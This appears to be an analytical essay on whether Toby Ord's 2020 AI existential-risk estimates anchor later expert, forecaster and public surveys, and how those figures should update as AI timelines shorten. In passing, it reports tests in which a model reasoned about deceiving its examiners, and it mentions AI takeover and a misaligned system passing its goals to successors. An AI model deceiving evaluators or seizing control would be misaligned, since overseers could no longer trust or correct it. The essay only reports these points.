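The comparison can't detect small effects. Different people answered each time, and the median can stay at 5 per cent while many answers above and below it change. The researchers who replied also may not represent those who didn't. A commenter on Hadshar's post gives the 2022 response rate as 17 per cent and suspects that worried people were more likely to answer.

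Reports of these surveys often feature another statistic that does contain the number 10. DailyAI, an AI news site, reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. It is easy to remember this as "AI researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction", which would match Ord. Ten invented answers show why it doesn't mean that:

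0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 per cent

The median answer is 5 per cent. The mean is 10.4 per cent, and nearly half of that comes from the one person who said 50 per cent. Forty per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. A writer could therefore truthfully cite the mean to support Ord's one-in-ten estimate, or cite the median to argue that the typical answer is half his.

In one version of the question, 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median must be at least as high as Ord's one-in-ten figure. Other versions in the same survey produced medians of about 5 per cent. DailyAI also reproduces a post in which AI Impacts describes these respondents as giving "over 10%", while the article says "at least". The difference matters because many respondents answered exactly 10 per cent.

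AI Impacts' main question could also push estimates up. In 2022, respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. A person with no idea of the answer might start by giving each outcome 20 per cent, only because there are five options, and then adjust. The same person might have started from 50 per cent if the only options had been "extremely bad" and "anything else".

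### People who work on the risk

The influence of Ord's figures should be clearest in communities that discuss existential risk. In September 2020, six months after the book came out, users of LessWrong, a forum that shares many readers with effective-altruist sites, posted forecasts of existential risk in a public thread. Anyone who posted could read the earlier forecasts first and might have anchored on them, so agreement in the thread is weak evidence even if nobody had read Ord.

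Private surveys avoid that problem, though respondents still talk to each other. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. Their median estimate was 30 per cent. The question had no end date and didn't require a catastrophe in Ord's sense.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed those attending. They asked for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them:

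- The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent.
- The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent.
- The lowest was 5 per cent and the highest 95.
- Nine people, or 15 per cent, gave 70 per cent or more.

The question covers all causes, so the figure to compare it with is Ord's one in six. At a constant yearly rate, his estimate for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be

1 − (5/6)^0.74 ≈ 0.126

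The median is about twice that. At least three-quarters of the respondents gave 14 per cent or more. Most were above Ord's one-in-six total, and nearly all would have been familiar with it. If his numbers lowered their estimates, something else raised them by more.

Part of the gap comes from the wording. Some respondents said permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe, for instance if AI systems ran the world but preserved human values. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it.

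Selection also matters, because people who consider the risk tiny are unlikely to build a career on it or be invited to take part. A critic of the survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular group of effective-altruist organisations, then promoted essays by prominent members of that group, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser partly accepted the criticism of the guest list, but thought that many respondents had answered before reading the essays.

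Putting the groups in order of their likely contact with Ord's work gives this pattern:

| Group | Likely contact with Ord's figures | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | None; the book wasn't out | Extremely bad outcome, given human-level AI | 5% |
| General public, 2022 tournament | Very little | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Little | Extremely bad outcome, given human-level AI | 5% |
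| Superforecasters, 2022 | Could see one in ten during the tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same, and more links to effective altruism | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| People working on AI risk, 2021 | Extensive | Future drastically worse because of AI | 30% |
| Summit respondents, 2026 | Extensive | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

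Estimates are highest in the groups that know Ord best, but they don't cluster around his figures. Summit respondents' answers also range from well below his total to near certainty, and anchoring on his figures should have produced a narrower range. The pattern fits better with people joining the field because they already expect disaster, or coming to expect it from the arguments they meet there. The outcomes differ too much for the table to support a stronger conclusion.

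### Round numbers

People's estimates can also match Ord's because most people, when asked for a small percentage, choose a number like 1, 5, 10 or 20. If everyone picks whichever of these is proportionally closest to what they believe, 10 covers beliefs from about 7.1 per cent (√(5 × 10)) to about 14.1 per cent (√(10 × 20)). Two people who both write 10 may therefore hold beliefs that differ by as much as a factor of two.

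Now suppose that a hundred people who have never heard of Ord hold views spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent, so that as many fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 10 and 100. The expected number who write exactly 10 is

100 × log₁₀(2) / 3 ≈ 10

Another calculation gives the number whose belief falls within the factor of three that Ord allows himself:

100 × log₁₀(9) / 3 ≈ 32

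So about a tenth of the group would match Ord's estimate exactly, and nearly a third would agree with him by his own standard, even if no one had borrowed his figure or relied on common evidence. A list of people who say 10 per cent therefore means little without a count of everyone who gave a different figure. The spread in this example is invented, but the AI experts' answers in the tournament were scattered fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty, apart from two much lower ones.

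### Percentages and odds

The format in which people answer can matter far more than rounding. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the general public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X" after showing them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median in the follow-up was 1 in 15 million.

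0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The second answer is 750,000 times lower than the first. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per cent to one in 30 million. Both differences are far larger than the factor of three that Ord allowed for in his own estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Commenters on its announcement disagreed. One thought the format was enough to explain the result, because people usually see percentages used for elections and odds for lotteries. Another attributed the result to the examples and proposed swapping them, so that one group would answer in percentages after seeing the lightning and president examples, and a second would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

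An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller could be enormous. Karger acknowledged on the podcast that nobody yet knows how to get people to reliably estimate the probability of very unlikely events.

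Ord gave his estimates as odds, in a table that goes down to one in a billion, and still put the risk from AI at one in ten. Using odds therefore doesn't by itself force a low answer from someone who has thought about the subject for years. But surveys of the public, AI researchers and superforecasters usually report percentages, and a person choosing between 1 and 99 can hardly avoid answering close to 10.

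An experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 shows that a number can influence people even when they know it is meaningless. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what they thought the percentage was. The median answer was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65.

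Ord's one-in-ten estimate deserves more attention than a number from a wheel, so it should have at least as much effect on someone who knows little about AI. The lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts suggests that it may not have a similar effect on someone with a settled opinion.

### How to test Ord's figures directly

None of these surveys randomly assigned who saw Ord's figures. In the tournament, both groups had the same documentation. In the other surveys, people had read the book or not for their own reasons, and those reasons probably also affected their estimates.

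A forecasting tournament could easily include the missing experiment. Before showing anyone background material, the organisers would ask for a first estimate and which published figures the person remembered. They would then assign people at random to one of four versions of the same briefing on AI:

1. No earlier estimates.
2. Ord's one in ten, with his name and a short description of his work.
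3. The same figure, described only as one earlier answer.
4. Fodor's 0.05 per cent, described in the same way.

If the second group moved towards 10 per cent but the third did not, the cause would be deference to Ord. If both moved equally, his reputation would be irrelevant and anchoring would be the likelier explanation. The fourth group would show whether a very low number shifts estimates as much as a high one. The organisers should also check whether people who started above 10 per cent came down, because a briefing that only alarmed people would not lower their estimates. Half of each group could answer in percentages and half in odds.

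The experiment would need more people than the 2022 tournament had. If estimates within a group typically vary by a factor of ten either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), detecting a doubling of the typical answer four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.301² ≈ 173

people in each group, or roughly 700 in all. The tournament had 169 altogether, but AI Impacts' 2023 survey had four times as many as the experiment would need. AI researchers would also be better subjects than effective altruists, many of whom learned Ord's number years ago and can no longer give an estimate without knowing it.

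## The figures after their inputs changed

In 2020 Ord gave even odds that people would develop something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and in 2026 he gave even odds that AI powerful enough to take over the world would exist by 2038. His one-in-ten estimate was the 2020 probability multiplied by a 20 per cent chance of losing control, so a change this large ought to affect it. Ord has discussed the risks publicly several times since the book came out, but he appears not to have replaced the one-in-ten or one-in-six estimate.

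### The 2024 talk

The question people ask Ord most often is how the risks have changed. He answered it in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective-altruist conference on 4 February 2024. The talk covered about five years of changes, because he had finished writing *The Precipice* well before it was published.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential danger lay in the extreme cases, which now looked less likely. He gave no update on how much damage a given amount of warming does.

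Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn. Ord had kept his 2020 estimate low partly because nobody knew how existing arsenals could cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

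The news on pandemics was mixed. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, and the previous record was ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might help more people build a biological weapon.

Ord thought some changes in AI had lowered the risk and others had raised it. The book's main scenario involved an agent, a system that acts in the world to pursue a goal, as the leading game-playing programs of the time did. Language models were not inherently agents, so he thought the scenario no longer directly applied. They had also learned what people value from the large amount of human writing they were trained on, so the remaining difficulty was getting them to adopt those values. Ord also counted it as good news that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. However, the world's largest technology companies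 had started racing one another, and he feared that they would push AI developers into riskier releases.

Ord knew his audience wanted new numbers but declined to give any. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said that "none of them have moved that far".

Ord saw a clear direction of change in only two of the risks, and these hardly affect his total because he had put each at just 0.1 per cent. A change in the AI risk could alter the total a great deal, but he saw no clear direction for it.

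### Interviews and essays since the talk

By November 2025, Ord had partly reversed his point about agents. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that developers now trained language models further by rewarding them for success at tasks such as programming. This had made the models "more like agents again", which he found sad because they might work against the people using them. He described tests in which a model reasoned about how to deceive its examiners. He gave no probability, but he considered AI the greatest current risk and the case for worrying about it less speculative than in 2020, though he also thought that progress might stall or that alignment might turn out to be fairly easy.

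Ord also listed four ways AI could ruin humanity's future: a takeover by AI, a person or government using AI to seize power, weapons such as viruses designed with AI's help, and a gradual loss of wealth and influence to AI systems. He did not know which was most dangerous. Of the four, only the takeover is certainly part of his one-in-ten figure.

Ord's most specific new number is 2038, his median date for the arrival of transformative AI. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He gives both in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March, where he argues that nobody should be confident about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He repeated the median in an 80,000 Hours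 interview with Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026. Wiblin's written summary includes the 2038 median but gives no probability of catastrophe.

In the transcript of that interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord supposes a 1-in-100 risk of human extinction to show that even a small risk would justify an enormous effort. Such a risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A careless reader could easily mistake this hypothetical figure for a new estimate and report that Ord had cut his one-in-ten figure tenfold.

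### Working the update

Ord said in 2020 that his 50 per cent estimate agreed with surveys of AI experts. Forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. Ord cites a Metaculus average that fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five within a five-year period, and surveys of AI researchers whose expected waiting times shortened by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If the chance of losing control stays at Ord's 20 per cent, the risk becomes

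0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

If the risk given transformative AI stays at 20 per cent, someone who is 95 per cent sure that such AI will arrive gets a total risk of 19 per cent. Ord's own interval leaves about a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a hundred years or never comes, so his input is now about 90 per cent and his result about 18 per cent.

| Source of the first input | What has to arrive | By | Chance | Risk if 20% is unchanged | Chance of losing control that gives 10% |
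|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Something more intelligent than humanity | 2120 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, as most panelists judge it | 2100 | 80% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2126 | About 90% | 18% | 11.1% |
| Illustration | As Ord, 2020 | 2120 | 95% | 19% | 10.5% |

If Ord gives transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2038, his new median, and still puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent, the risk from systems that arrive in the next twelve years is already 10 per cent, equal to his entire original estimate.

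The thresholds differ, however. For the panel, AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Ord's threshold, surpassing humanity as a whole, is higher, so 80 per cent may be too high for his 2020 question. It may also be too low, because the panel's period ends twenty years before his and AGI counts only if most panelists recognise it.

Ord's other factor, the 20 per cent chance of losing control, was for AI more intelligent than humanity, some of which might lack the ability to take over. His 2026 threshold for transformative AI requires that ability, so the chance of losing control to a system that meets it could well be higher.

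Changing the AI row to 16 or 18 per cent and keeping the other rows the same raises the combined risk from about 18 per cent to 23 or 25 per cent. One in six would become roughly one in four, which happens to be close to the median estimate of the leaders surveyed in February 2026.

### What has to change for the answer to stay at 10 per cent

Accepting the panel's 80 per cent while keeping the risk at 10 per cent implies a 12.5 per cent chance of losing control. With Ord's 90 per cent, the implied chance is about 11 per cent, little more than half his original 20. The change sounds smaller when expressed as the chance that humanity stays in charge, which rises from 80 per cent to 89. Anyone who still puts the risk at 10 per cent but can't explain that rise is probably repeating the figure.

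Ord has given possible reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that the gradual AI self-improvement companies now describe looks "somewhat safer" because people can watch what is happening and correct mistakes. In older accounts, a program that could not yet speak English might rewrite itself a thousand times in a day, so people had to get everything right before they started it. Present systems also do much of their reasoning in readable English, which he considers extraordinarily lucky. He also expects the danger to become obvious to governments as it gets closer.

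But in the same interview he gave four reasons why self-improvement could increase the risk:

- AI's abilities could grow faster than research on controlling it.
- A misaligned system could pass its own goals on to its successors.
- Society could miss the chance to learn from less powerful systems.
- The first company to succeed could get so far ahead that everyone has more reason to race.

Early arrival also leaves less time to prepare. Ord has therefore given arguments for both raising and lowering the 20 per cent, but he has not said what the figure should now be.

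He thinks AI may not reach human level by 2040, partly because countries might agree to stop developing it. This argument is easy to count twice. Someone who uses a possible treaty to lower the chance that AI reaches human level by then shouldn't also use it to lower the chance of losing control.

### Who recalculated and who repeated

Carlsmith raised his total without showing which steps he had changed, but Robins published both sets of inputs. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Robins raised the chance of AGI by 2040 from 85 to 95 per cent and the chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI from 20 to 30 per cent. He explains that a run of serious but limited AI incidents had got the attention of companies and officials, which made him think danger would probably emerge gradually enough for people to respond.

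These two changes almost exactly cancel. With both at their June values and his other August answers unchanged, Robins's nine claims give a risk of 42.0 per cent. Raising only the chance of AGI increases the risk to 46.9 per cent, and also raising the chance of stopping it lowers the risk to 42.2 per cent, the figure he published before deferring to superforecasters. Robins thus accepted earlier AI and lowered the conditional risk for a stated reason, with almost no change in the total, and readers can check this because he listed his steps.

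Superforecasters' estimates have also barely moved, though nobody can check their reasoning. In the 2022 tournament, their median chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13 per cent. In a survey from May and June 2026, which Robins cites, it was 2.4 per cent. Yet they now seem to expect AGI much sooner. Answers given after the tournament implied roughly a 23 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, whereas the institute's 2026 superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 if AGI arrives this century. They may have decided that AGI is less dangerous than they thought, or they may not have reconsidered the risk when they changed the date. The two groups may also have different members.

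The clearest cases of repetition are reports of Ord's view rather than forecasters' own estimates. Longterm Wiki, in a record last updated in January 2026, describes a "10% AI extinction estimate" and a one-in-six total for "this century" without mentioning that both date from 2020. In a May 2026 lecture, Leigh applied the one in six to "the coming century". Ord's remark that the numbers had not moved far gives such writers some support up to February 2024, but it doesn't show what he would say after publishing a median of 2038.

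Giving the year of the estimate avoids the problem. Stern's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* does this by opening with the words "In 2020". Readers then know that the estimate came before ChatGPT and can decide how much that matters.

None of the published cases covered here shows a forecaster who accepted a much earlier date for AI and restated the 10 per cent estimate without giving a reason. Ord comes closest, because he has changed his date and left the 10 per cent figure unchanged, but he has not restated it as his current view.

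### Whether an order-of-magnitude estimate has to move

Ord replied in 2024 that he had rounded the figures too coarsely for the changes to show, and the arithmetic supports this. If he rounds to the nearest power of ten, anything from about 3.2 to 31.6 per cent becomes one in ten. Results of 16, 18 and 19 per cent all fall within that range and within the factor of three he allowed in the book. He had also said in 2020 that an estimate of 2 per cent, a fifth of his own, would not be very different from it. An estimate of 18 per cent is proportionally closer, at less than twice his figure.

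The reply is weaker when applied to Ord's actual table. He listed unforeseen human-caused risks at 1 in 30 and other human-caused risks at 1 in 50, which differ by a factor of less than 1.7. If that difference was worth printing, so is the change from 10 to 18 per cent, which is a factor of 1.8.

A margin of error also normally means that the author doesn't know whether the estimate is too high or too low. Here the direction is known unless the chance of losing control has fallen. A funder like the Future Fund, which offered prizes for a shift of little more than a factor of two, would want to know about a shift by a factor of 1.8.

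Because Ord rounds the risk to a power of ten, evidence that AI is more likely to arrive, or will arrive sooner, could not raise his figure unless the chance of losing control rose too. Even if the chance of arrival doubled from 50 per cent to 100, the risk would be 20 per cent, which still rounds to one in ten. With a 90 per cent chance of arrival, the rounded figure would change only if Ord put the chance of losing control above 35 per cent or below 3.5 per cent.
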